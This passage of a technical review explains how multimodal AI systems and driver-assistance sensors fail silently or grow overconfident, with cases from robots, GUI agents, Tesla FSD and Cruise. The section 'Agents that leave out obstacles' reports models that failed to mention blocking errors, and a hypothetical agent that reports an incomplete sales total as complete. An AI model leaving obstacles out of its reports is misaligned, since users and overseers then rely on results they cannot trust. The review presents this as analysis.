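*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1% of the time with instructions and 69.1% of the time without any. For π0.5, the figures were 96.9% and 51.7%. Without instructions, both models succeeded only about 10% of the time on tasks that shared a single scene, where the image couldn't reveal the goal.

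When the researchers then requested different tasks that were possible in the same scenes, OpenVLA-OFT did the requested task 0.4% of the time and instead did the task from its training 78.6% of the time. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%.

Real robots behaved similarly. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. π0.5 completed the task with the requested object in 5.8% of trials and with the original object in 74.2%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 3.3% and 90.8%. Simple classifiers could still recover the requested object from the models' internal activations, as they could for captions in Hua and colleagues' experiment.

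The training data explains much of this. If every training scene comes with only one instruction, the image already identifies the task, and the instruction can't improve the robot's predictions at all. *APT* (2026) gives a general limit. The information that the instruction ℓ adds about the action a, once the model has the image v, satisfies

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v),

where H(ℓ | v) is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction after seeing the image. If a scene comes with one instruction 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, that uncertainty is only 0.29 bits. Training then offers little reward for using the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) shows how small the reward can be. A model trained and tested without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts at 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that had them.

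The image doesn't always dominate, though. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the requested object and put another in its place. Five of six models almost always reached for the old location. When asked for a different object in a familiar scene, three models went to the location of the scene's original task. The other three, including π0.5, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been during training, so for them the instruction had overridden the current image.

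In π0.5, the instruction can affect the arm's movement directly or by helping the model find the named object in the image. With both routes open, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The model was using the object's new position, but a learned link between the words and the old position usually outweighed it.

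Spoken instructions have had less testing. *Late Breaking Results* (Nan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of π0.5 that responds directly to speech, and reports competitive success on LIBERO. Since the original π0.5 completes half of LIBERO's tasks with no instruction, a good score is weak evidence that the robot is using the spoken instructions.

### How reliably current models see

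Whether an AI agent should rely on a screenshot depends partly on how well it can read one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers measured accuracy and also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

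The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and passed the stricter test on 92.4% of groups. Most models had more trouble with images than with text. On the stricter test, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 97.5% of the groups on mathematics and following procedures, but only 69.9% of those on vision. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 83.3% and 62.4%, respectively. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers.

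Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its overall score on the stricter test by 17.4 percentage points. The gain was 42.4 points in mathematics but only 3.1 points in vision. More reasoning may not help a model that has misread a picture, because it is still reasoning from the wrong facts.

These results make some reliance on text reasonable, but they don't justify ignoring images. The stricter test is harsh, since a model that is right 99% of the time would pass only 85% of groups if its errors were independent. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had failed, so error rates on ordinary screenshots may be lower. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions, also finds consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that are easy for people.

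### Screenshots and page structure

Computer-use agents often receive a screenshot along with the page's code or accessibility tree. The two can disagree when the page changes between captures, or when the code or tree lists an element that isn't on the screen. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37.4% of the screens in one Android collection had at least one such "ghost" element.

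One study tested conflicting inputs in 120 cases from real web pages by changing one piece of text in the page structure and leaving the screenshot alone. Given only the screenshot, seven models read the text correctly 85% to 93% of the time. When they were also given the altered structure, they gave its false answer 41% to 79% of the time. Where a model had read the screenshot correctly on its own, the false text changed its answer in 30% to 75% of cases. Two people given the same kind of conflicting material followed the structure 3% of the time.

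Unedited pages caused similar errors. When a clock, counter or price ticker had changed since the page's structure was captured, four open models reported the old value in 38% to 88% of cases, though this test had only 42 examples. They rarely made a mistake when the structure merely held a description that differed from the visible text. Most of the general-purpose models also followed the screenshot when the conflict was about an icon or a switch. The errors occur mainly when the structure contains text that looks like a direct answer to the question.

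Relying on structure can still be the right choice. When the researchers blurred the relevant part of the screenshot, accuracy fell to 54–59%, and adding the correct structure raised it to at least 95%. In *A11y-Compressor* (2026), an agent completed 15.6% of tasks with the accessibility tree and 7.0% with screenshots. But both inputs led to errors when a privacy notice covered a flight-booking page. With the screenshot, the agent recognized the notice but clicked in the wrong place, and with the tree, it didn't recognize that the notice was blocking the page.

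The way an agent acts can also determine which input dominates. Some agents click at screen coordinates, while others pick an item from a numbered list taken from the structure. Two agents that used coordinates followed the false structure in 2% to 7% of cases, compared with 80% to 100% for models that chose from a list. Telling GPT-5.4 that the screenshot was authoritative nearly eliminated its errors when it only had to answer questions. A similar instruction barely helped open models that had to choose from a list, because the list contained the false text.

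### A payment that failed

Suppose an agent is paying an electricity bill. The screenshot shows "Payment failed", but the page's code also contains the words "Payment successful". The website may load both messages in advance and hide the one it doesn't need. Or the payment may have gone through on a second attempt, after the agent took the screenshot.

The right conclusion depends on how often the hidden words appear after a failed payment. If 5% of payments fail, and the agent reads "failed" on 95% of screens after a failure and 1% after a success, then reading "failed" multiplies the odds of failure by 95, from 5:95 to 5:1, or an 83% chance.

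If the website includes the success message on every page, the hidden text adds no information and the chance of failure stays at 83%. But if the message appears after 99% of successes and only 2% of failures, finding it divides the odds of failure by about 50. The chance of failure then drops to 9%, and the agent would be right to follow the structure. This assumes that errors in the screenshot and the structure are independent.

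| What the hidden success message means | Chance that the payment failed |
|---|---|
| The website always includes it | 83% |
| It almost always matches the real result | 9% |

An agent shows modality dominance if it reports success in both situations. Zhang and colleagues' tests suggest that this could easily happen. They used 114 "ghost elements", which were listed in the structure but absent from the screen. Three open models said the elements were visible in 75% to 99% of cases, while a fourth did so in 19%. The tests didn't include the newest commercial models.

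The error may also be hard to undo. In short web tasks, the researchers altered the structure only at the first step and gave accurate information afterwards. The agent recovered at most 3% of the time when it had followed the false structure and the task needed at least two steps. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes "fake-success" cases, in which software treats a task as complete without evidence from the screen. It traces 88 of 335 failures to interface information that was missing, out of date or not tied to the element the agent was about to use.

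If the agent wrongly reports success, the bill goes unpaid, and if it wrongly assumes failure and tries again, the user may pay twice. When the two messages conflict, the agent should check the account's payment history or the bank's list of transactions before reporting success or retrying. Rereading the page's code would only return the same hidden message.

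## Silent degradation of inputs

Silent degradation occurs when an input gets worse or goes missing and the system continues without detecting or reporting the problem. An agent that finds both "failed" and "successful" on a payment page has a conflict it could detect, but a degraded or missing input may not produce one.

Three separate things go wrong. The input worsens, for example because low sun shines into a camera. The system doesn't detect that the picture has become unreliable. The user gets no warning in time to act, which can happen even when the system detects the problem. Suppose a car detects 80% of the occasions when glare blinds its camera and warns the driver in time on 75% of those. The driver then gets a useful warning on 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of occasions. Perfect detection would raise this only to 75%, because a quarter of the warnings would still come too late.

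Detecting degradation also matters when the system has a second sensor. In the earlier distance example, the radar's typical error of 0.29 metres gave it a weight of 0.75, which left 0.25 for the camera. If fog raises the camera's error from 0.5 to 5 metres and the software keeps the old weights, the combined distance has an error of √((0.75 × 0.29)² + (0.25 × 5)²) ≈ 1.3 metres. That is more than four times the error of the radar alone, but the software still reports an error of 0.25 metres.

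### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The largest public case concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla driver assistance system that steers and brakes using cameras alone. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and alert the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether this degradation detection system works.

The one death in the case happened on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. Two people from a Toyota 4Runner had stopped to direct traffic around an earlier collision when a Tesla Model Y hit the Toyota and killed one of them, a 71-year-old woman. Arizona police said the sun had been in the Tesla driver's eyes and didn't charge the driver, according to Lincoln Daily News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. Glare had also contributed to the earlier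 collision.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the fatal crash to NHTSA, seven months after it happened |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to its degradation detection |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, with four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, with nine crashes |
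| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 detailed requests for information |
| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA extends the deadline for eight of them |

The estimated number of vehicles covered rose from 2.4 million to 3.2 million with the upgrade. NHTSA is looking at six more incidents that may be related.

In 2024, NHTSA described the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By the time it closed the preliminary evaluation, it instead suspected a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

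The nine failures can't show how often the system fails, because investigators started from crashes, and a warning that came early enough to prevent one would not have produced a crash report. NHTSA has now asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would at least make it possible to calculate a crash rate. The count of nine may also be too low, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all such crashes.

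### Why an impaired camera can seem to work

When glare, fog or dust degrades a camera's view, the problem is harder to notice than a dead camera because valid images keep arriving.

Fog shows how misleading such an image can be. The contrast between an object and its background falls with distance d roughly as

C = C₀e^(−βd),

where C₀ is the contrast up close and β depends on the density of the fog. Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which makes β about 3 divided by the visibility. If visibility is 150 metres, the lane markings 20 metres ahead keep 67% of their contrast, and a stopped car 100 metres ahead keeps 14%. The nearby road looks fairly normal, so the software can follow the lane well. Meanwhile the car it needs to brake for has almost vanished, and an image in which a car has vanished looks much like an image of an empty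 road.

At 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 104 metres to stop. An alert therefore has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. If it comes only one second before, the car is 29 metres away and hits the obstacle before the driver starts to brake.

Some degradation starts inside the car. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that FSD sometimes fails to detect condensation that forms between the camera lens and its outer cover in cold or humid weather. Drivers would have to look at the camera feeds to notice it. Electrek gives no figures on how common this is, and NHTSA's files mostly cover conditions outside the car.

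### What Tesla tells its drivers

According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 2024 update changed Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and whether it tested their effect on drivers. Without a chime, a driver looking out of the side window can miss the alert even when the car has detected the problem.

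It can make sense for an alert to sound less often, because drivers learn to ignore a chime that sounds at every brief flash of sunlight. Carmakers face the same trade-off with unnecessary braking. NHTSA has asked how Tesla reduced false detections of poor visibility and whether the system then missed more real cases. Tesla's answers would show whether it gave up useful warnings to reduce annoying ones.

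Drivers also form expectations before they set off. NHTSA asks Tesla whether several public statements match what the system can do. In one, Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post claiming that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla wrote that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. A driver who believes these statements has less reason to take over when visibility gets worse. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that poor visibility had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene.

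The Arizona crash is a harder case because glare affected the human as well. Low sun or thick fog can blind the cameras and the supervising driver at once. This is a common-cause error, in which a single cause makes several channels wrong together. A timely alert is still useful because a driver who can't see can slow down, but telling the driver to look harder would not be enough.

### Tesla's fixes

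Tesla concluded from its own analysis that its updated degradation detection "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed. Affecting a crash could mean preventing it, reducing its severity or alerting the driver earlier. Nine crashes are too few to estimate reliably what share the update could affect. Even if they were a random sample, the true share might be anywhere between 7% and 70%. NHTSA said in March 2026 that it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and that the available data raised concerns about the updated version too.

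On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also described "direct photon-counting" as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation cameras suffer in glare. The name suggests that the network uses raw readings from the image sensor instead of a processed image. This could help because processing can discard detail that the sensor recorded. If a sensor records 4,096 levels of brightness and processing compresses them evenly to 256, every sixteen raw levels become one, and a grey car against a slightly brighter sky can disappear.

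However, raw readings can't recover light that the sensor never recorded properly. A saturated pixel gives the same value whether it records the sun alone or the sun partly blocked by a truck. In fog and dust, much of the light from an object scatters before it reaches the lens. Tesla's claim was about glare, but the investigation also covers fog and dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla which cars and software versions have the feature, and for its test results and its assessment of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

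In one request, NHTSA asks for the internal messages, test records and technical documents behind "Radar Saves Us", a document that Tesla submitted. The agency considers it particularly relevant to the changes in degradation detection and to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The document isn't public. Its title suggests that Tesla's engineers may have found cases in which radar detected what cameras missed, though a title is weak evidence. Such cases would matter to the dispute over whether Teslas should have kept radar.

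Much of what Tesla has submitted may stay secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of its first answers confidential permanently, including explanations of how FSD behaves in reduced visibility and what data the cars record. Tesla argued that competitors could use the information to improve their technology. As a result, outsiders know that FSD lost or missed vehicles ahead, but they don't know the software's confidence in its view at the time.

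By 5 December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation. The latest public document, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), gave Tesla until 23 September to answer the requests about photon counting and "Radar Saves Us", among others. No answers have been published. NHTSA typically finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek, which would mean by September 2027. Carrier Management (2026) notes that the agency could then seek a recall if it finds a safety defect, and that Tesla usually fixes such problems with over-the-air software updates. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that Tesla has meanwhile settled a lawsuit over the Arizona crash and says it has changed the cameras on older vehicles.

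### Does a camera-only car belong here?

If the sun blinded every camera facing the obstacle, no channel carried the information the car needed, so the crash wasn't a sensor fusion failure in the strict sense.

NHTSA's wording allows for some exceptions. In a crash where FSD never detected the vehicle ahead, the cameras may have provided no useful data. But "lost track of" means that FSD had detected the vehicle earlier, and those earlier readings are also a channel. Glare in the image doesn't mean that a car seen two seconds ago has gone. If the software dropped the track when the glare began and then drove as though the lane were empty, it discarded evidence, much as Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's past positions. Cameras with overlapping views could also disagree if one was blinded and another was in shadow. Only Tesla's logs can show whether either happened.

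Silent degradation can also happen without fusion, though, and a camera-only car is a useful example because no other sensor can hide the problem. A car with radar might brake in time even if its software hadn't noticed that the camera was blind, and the fault in the self-check would stay unknown until the radar missed an obstacle too. The Tesla cases therefore show what happens when software can't judge the quality of its inputs, but they offer little evidence about how to combine sensors.

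### Detectors that lose a sensor

In experiments, unlike in crash files, researchers can remove one sensor and measure the loss with everything else unchanged. Many of these experiments use nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded with sensors including six cameras and a roof lidar. Researchers usually measure performance by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector locates more objects correctly with fewer false detections.

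Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2023) designed a detector called UniBEV to cope with missing inputs. They report that its score fell from 64.2 with cameras and lidar to 58.2 with lidar alone and 35.0 with cameras alone. Its average over the three conditions was 52.5, compared with 43.5 for BEVFusion, a widely used mid-level fusion design.

BEVFusion does badly without lidar partly because of its training. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *MetaBEV* that their own detector beat the standard version of BEVFusion by 35.5 points on nuScenes' combined detection score when the lidar was missing. Both detectors had the same images, so the cameras can't explain the gap. A network trained only with both inputs learns to use lidar features to interpret camera features. If the lidar fails and the software fills the lidar's part of the grid with zeros, the network receives input close to what an empty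 road would produce.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report the same dependence in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*. They tested detectors with fewer lidar beams, a narrower lidar view, blocked cameras and the complete loss of either sensor. They attribute the large drops in performance in earlier designs to each sensor's features depending on the other's.

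A misaligned sensor is harder to notice than a missing one. If a knock turns the lidar by 1° relative to the camera, a point 50 metres away shifts sideways by about 0.9 metres, which is wider than a pedestrian. Both sensors still deliver complete, sharp data, and each would pass a check of its own output because the error is only in their alignment with each other. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors against ten kinds of corruption, including misalignment in space and in time, and found that the damage depended on the kind of corruption and on how the detector combined its inputs.

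These scores measure how much worse the detections get, but not whether the detector became less confident or whether anything in the car would have raised an alarm. 35 points might be enough for a car that detects the loss of its lidar and slows down, but far too little for one that continues at 65 mph. The experiments also make the problem easier than it is on the road, because a lidar that stops sending data is easy to detect, whereas fog thins out the lidar points gradually.

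### Answers about images that aren't there

A multimodal model can also lose its image input, when an upload fails or a screenshot comes back blank. Models give confident and often correct answers to questions about an image that nobody provided, which Asadi and colleagues (2026) call a "mirage". *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes this finding and adds that the same mechanism may operate when an image is present.

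The correct answers are more worrying, because they can hide a missing image. A model can answer many questions without one, since a fire engine is usually red and a kitchen usually has a sink. Suppose a model scores 75% on a test with images and 60% without them. If seeing an image never makes a right answer wrong, the images helped with only 15 of every 100 questions. When one image in ten fails to load, accuracy drops from 75% to 73.5%. Few developers would notice, although the model answered a tenth of the questions without seeing the image. The robot model π0.5 similarly completed half of its simulated tasks without any instruction.

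Replacing a model's input images with black ones is a simple check, because any scene the model then describes must be invented. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) did this with all its test images in one experiment. The study's examples also show that a wrong explanation can sound convincing. For one picture, the correct label was that a plane was flying, but the model explained its answer by describing a person on a swing.

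Models have trouble declining to answer even when the image is intact. *VisionTrap* (2025) tested models with surreal images and unanswerable questions. When given a list of options, the older open model LLaVA failed to abstain in 99% of cases and mostly picked the first option. PaliGemma answered most of the 500 questions with a stock sentence about not being trained for them, but a refusal doesn't prove that a model detected a problem. Counting refusals might give a model a high score even if it would refuse whatever the image showed.

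A question about a missing object is a related test. If someone asks what colour the dog's collar is and the photo contains no dog, the image is fine but the question has a false premise. In *Grounding the Ungroundable*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) call the ability to notice this fragile even in the strongest published systems. In the benchmark they used, 27% of the questions ask about something absent. Their system is a chain of open models in which a second model checks the premise without seeing the first one's answer. It scored 54.65 overall, against 45.53 for the best published system, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Thinking, and most of the gain came from questions about absent things. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the gap may be smaller now.

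A model can detect that something is missing from its input and still answer as if it were there. In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) found that models often treat words in a question as part of the image when nothing in the image supports them, even though a particular group of neurons responds distinctively to exactly those words. The models made fewer such errors when the researchers used these neurons' activity to reinterpret the question or correct the output.

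Similarly, models in experiments by Barua and colleagues relied less on an image when it was blurred, but this shift is invisible to the user. Someone who asks about a blurred photo and gets a fluent answer has no way of knowing that it is based mainly on the caption.

### Agents that leave out obstacles

AI agents often get much clearer notice of a missing input than cars do. A car gets no message when fog degrades its sensor data, but an agent gets a plain-text error when the computer can't find a file. The agent then has to pass that information on.

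*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions.

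Suppose a company asks an agent to add up its sales for the year from twelve monthly files, but the March file is missing. The agent gets an error, adds up the other eleven and presents the sum as the annual total. If sales are about the same every month, that total is 8% too low. Now suppose the March file is there, but a failed export cut it off after the tenth day. The agent opens it without an error, and the total is about 6% too low. The report looks the same in both cases.

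Only the second case is a failure of detection, which a better check of the input, such as counting the days in each file, would fix. In the first case the agent detected the problem but did not report it, like a car that registers glare but does not sound a chime for the driver. More checks would not fix this, because the agent could leave out their results too. The first case still counts as silent degradation because the user relies on a result without knowing that an input was missing.

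OpenAI's remedy, an instruction to report obstacles, gives some evidence about why its models omitted them. If the instruction works, the model probably had the error message but didn't treat it as worth mentioning, because an instruction can't supply a message the model never received. This inference isn't certain. The same instruction might also make a model look more carefully for problems, and a message from hundreds of steps earlier may have had little influence by the time the agent wrote its summary.

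A reader can often tell from the agent's log whether it noticed that the file was missing. If the agent searched other folders after the error, or filled in March with an average of February and April, it had noticed. If it carried on as though the file had opened, it may have missed the error. The two cases can't be told apart from the final report alone, so a test that grades only the report will count them as the same mistake.

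## Overconfidence after combining inputs

Overconfident fusion occurs when a system assigns its combined estimate more certainty than the evidence supports. Even when the estimate is fairly accurate, the excess certainty can lead a planner to pass too close to a pedestrian or a tracker to give new readings too little weight relative to old ones.

In the fog example, the combined error estimate was too small because the software kept using the camera's clear-weather error. The combined estimate can be too small even when the estimate for each sensor is right, because the sensors' errors may be related.

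### Errors that move together

Suppose two sensors measure the same distance, each with an error variance of 1, and the software averages the readings. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the average has the variance

σ² = (1 + 1 + 2ρ) / 4 = (1 + ρ) / 2.

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is 0.5. If ρ is 0.8, the variance is 0.9, so the second sensor removes a tenth of the variance instead of half. Software that assumes independence reports 0.5 in both cases. When ρ is 0.8 and the errors are normally distributed, a range meant to miss the true distance 5% of the time misses it about 14% of the time.

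Adding more sensors of the same kind doesn't help much. For n sensors with correlation ρ, the combined variance is (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n, which never falls below ρ. Ten sensors with a correlation of 0.8 have a combined variance of 0.82, while the formula for independent errors gives 0.1. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) uses the extreme case in which the second estimate is a copy of the first. Reporting a variance of 0.5 is then unjustified because the copy adds no information.

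Two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen have correlated errors, as do two neural networks trained on the same mislabelled images. The software often has no record of this correlation. Gammelli and colleagues give examples of when this happens, such as when a system combines tracks from separate filters, exchanges estimates across a network, or reuses information from a map.

Exchanging estimates can lead a system to use the same information several times, a problem that Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues call "data incest" in *Decentralized Data Fusion*. Suppose car A sends its estimate of a cyclist's position to car B, which averages it with its own estimate and sends back the result. If each original estimate had a variance of 1, the average has a variance of 0.5. If car A then combines this reply with its original estimate as if the two were independent, it reports a variance of 0.33.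 The real variance is 0.56, because car A has counted its own reading twice. Adopting the reply unchanged would have given car A an estimate with a variance of 0.5.

### When two detectors agree

Yes-or-no evidence has the same weakness. Suppose two neural networks detect cyclists in images from the same camera. Each raises an alarm for 90% of images with a cyclist and 10% of images without one, so an alarm from either network multiplies the odds of a cyclist by 9. If the odds start even, one alarm raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%. Two alarms raise them to 81 to 1, or 98.8%, but only if the networks' errors are independent. If the second network always repeats the first, the odds stay at 9 to 1.

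Most real cases fall in between. Suppose a shared cause, such as a life-size photo of a cyclist on the back of a van, triggers both networks in 5% of the cases without a cyclist, and their other false alarms are independent. Both then raise a false alarm 5.3% of the time instead of 1%. When both networks raise an alarm, the odds that a cyclist is there are about 15 to 1. That leaves a 6% chance of no cyclist, but software that assumes independence would put it at 1.2%.

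The photo produces a common-cause error, and such errors can account for most joint failures even when they are rare. In the earlier example, radar and a camera each miss 1% of hazards. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause, this rises to 0.11%, eleven times as high. Experiments have also shown that an attacker can deceive systems that combine several sensors.

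### Covariance intersection

When software doesn't know how strongly two errors correlate, it can use a cautious rule called covariance intersection. For a single quantity, the rule is

1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²,

where ω is a number between 0 and 1. The usual formula for independent errors is the same except that both terms have a weight of 1. For Graf's two estimates with variance 1, any choice of ω gives a combined variance of 1, so the software doesn't claim a gain in precision that it can't justify.

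When only one quantity is being estimated, the best choice of ω picks the better sensor. The rule is more useful when the sensors have different strengths, as the roadside radar and camera did. The table shows the two sensors' typical errors and the figures that each method of combining their estimates would produce. Here ω is about 0.8 for the radar, which minimizes the sum of the two variances.

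| Estimate | Along the road | Sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 0.29 m | 0.24 m |
| Camera alone | 0.50 m | 0.10 m |
| Combined as independent | 0.25 m | 0.09 m |
| Covariance intersection | 0.31 m | 0.17 m |

The covariance intersection estimate has a smaller total variance than either sensor's estimate alone, but in each direction it is less precise than the better sensor's. *State Estimation* calls the method's results pessimistic because the method treats the inputs as fully correlated and can't benefit from any independent information they contain. A car that overestimated its uncertainty about every pedestrian would slow down for many who aren't in its way.

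Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the tightest possible guaranteed bound for two estimates when their correlation is completely unknown. A tighter bound may exist for three or more estimates. The guarantee holds only if the stated variance of each input is large enough, as *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains. Covariance intersection therefore wouldn't have corrected the camera's error estimate in fog, which was far too small before fusion.

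Measuring the correlation can be better than guarding against every possible value. If engineers know that it is 0.8, they can report a variance of 0.9, which is slightly lower than the cautious 1 and far more accurate than 0.5. To measure it, they need both sensors' errors at the same moments, so testing each sensor separately isn't enough.

### Certainty out of conflict

Correlated errors make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Some rules for combining evidence can also produce certainty from disagreement. The best-known example involves Dempster's rule, which multiplies the beliefs of two sources, discards contradictory combinations, and rescales the rest to sum to one.

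In 1984, Lotfi Zadeh described two doctors who examine the same patient. *Zadeh Example* in the R package dst gives the numbers for this example.

| Diagnosis | Doctor A | Doctor B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Brain tumour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The doctors agree only on the small chance of a tumour. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) shows that the contradictory combinations add up to 0.9999. The rule discards these and divides the remaining 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, which gives exactly 1. The combined diagnosis is therefore a brain tumour with certainty, although both doctors considered one very unlikely.

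A car that used this rule could make the same mistake. If the camera gave 99% to a cyclist and 1% to a plastic bag, while the lidar gave 99% to a post and 1% to a bag, the rule would give 100% to a bag, and the car would treat the object as safe to drive through.

Researchers disagree about what is at fault. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) points out that the rule assumes fully reliable sources and discards contradictions. In 2005, Rolf Haenni blamed Zadeh's model of the situation. The zeros support Haenni's view, because doctor A rules out concussion completely and no evidence from doctor B can reverse that. If each doctor instead gives 0.98 to the preferred diagnosis and 0.01 to each of the others, the same multiplication gives the tumour only 0.5% and splits the rest equally between meningitis and concussion.

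Sensors can easily produce such zeros. A classifier that has no category for an object assigns the right answer zero probability, however good its data. Leaving some probability for "something else" prevents this, as does discounting a source according to how often it is wrong. Another remedy is a version of Dempster's rule that keeps the conflict between sources in the result. The doctors' combined diagnosis would then include a conflict of 0.9999, an obvious reason to order another test.

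A check for high conflict wouldn't catch every problem. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) gives a different two-doctor example in which the rule produces the same questionable result whether the conflict is high or low.

### A track that ignores new readings

Overconfidence does more damage when the system reuses its own estimate, as every tracker does. Suppose a track of the car ahead has a variance of 0.01, which means a typical error of 10 centimetres. A new measurement has a variance of 1, or a typical error of one metre. The Kalman filter moves the estimate by a fraction of the difference between them:

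K = 0.01 / (0.01 + 1) ≈ 0.0099.

If the measurement places the car 5 metres closer than the track does, the estimate moves by about 5 centimetres.

That would be sensible if the track were so accurate. But a difference of 5 metres should then occur by chance less than once in a million readings, so either the reading is bad or the track's variance is wrong. The size of the difference doesn't affect K, which depends only on the two variances, so a reading 50 metres from the track would get the same weight as one 50 centimetres away.

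A tracker that treats 100 readings of a stationary object as independent, each with a variance of 1, can reach a stated variance of 0.01. If the errors in those readings have a correlation of 0.8, the real variance is 0.80, eighty times the stated one. Suppose a second, independent sensor, also with a variance of 1, then gives a reading 5 metres from the estimate. That reading should move the estimate by 2.2 metres, but with the stated variance it moves it by only 0.05 metres.

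Further readings correct the error slowly. If each new one also places the object 5 metres closer, the overconfident estimate moves less than half a metre after ten readings. Covering half the distance takes 100 readings, or ten seconds at ten readings per second.

The gate can reject the readings that would show an overconfident track is wrong. With the usual cut-off for one measurement, 6.63, it rejects any reading more than 2.6 metres from the overconfident track. With the real variance of 0.80, it would accept readings up to 3.5 metres away. To avoid losing these readings, engineers usually add some uncertainty to the track at every step, but they have to choose how much.

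### Cruise and the articulated bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), Cruise explains that the bus was pulling out of a stop in front of the car. The car detected both sections at first, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the car's lane. When the bus slowed down, the software still determined that the bus was moving forward, based on the predicted movement of the hidden front section, and the car braked too late.

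Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* puts the impact at about 10 mph and states that the car reacted to the predicted movement of the front section instead of the actual movement of the rear section. Nobody was injured. Cruise calls the damage to its car minor, while Claims Journal (2023) calls it moderate.

The crash appears to meet the three-question test for a fusion failure. The bus's rear section was in view and slowing down, the software gave more weight to an outdated expectation, and a car that had used the current evidence would have braked earlier. That evidence was unusually strong because the two sections of a bus on a straight road have to move at almost the same speed, so a slowing rear section means the front is slowing too.

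Whether the software was overconfident in the technical sense is less clear. It may have assigned too little uncertainty to the hidden front section, so that the slowing rear section had hardly any influence, much like the 5-metre surprise. Or it may have followed a fixed rule that the rear section goes wherever the front is predicted to go, in which case a larger variance would have changed nothing. Cruise calls the problem one of prediction, doesn't mention variances or a disagreement between sensors, and leaves the cause field as "not reported". The comparison with an overconfident track is therefore only an analogy.

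Both explanations are consistent with the filing's statement that the error could occur only if the bus slowed within a few seconds of its front section disappearing from view. This timing suggests that the software stopped relying on the hidden section after a while, as a tracker does when it deletes a coasted track.

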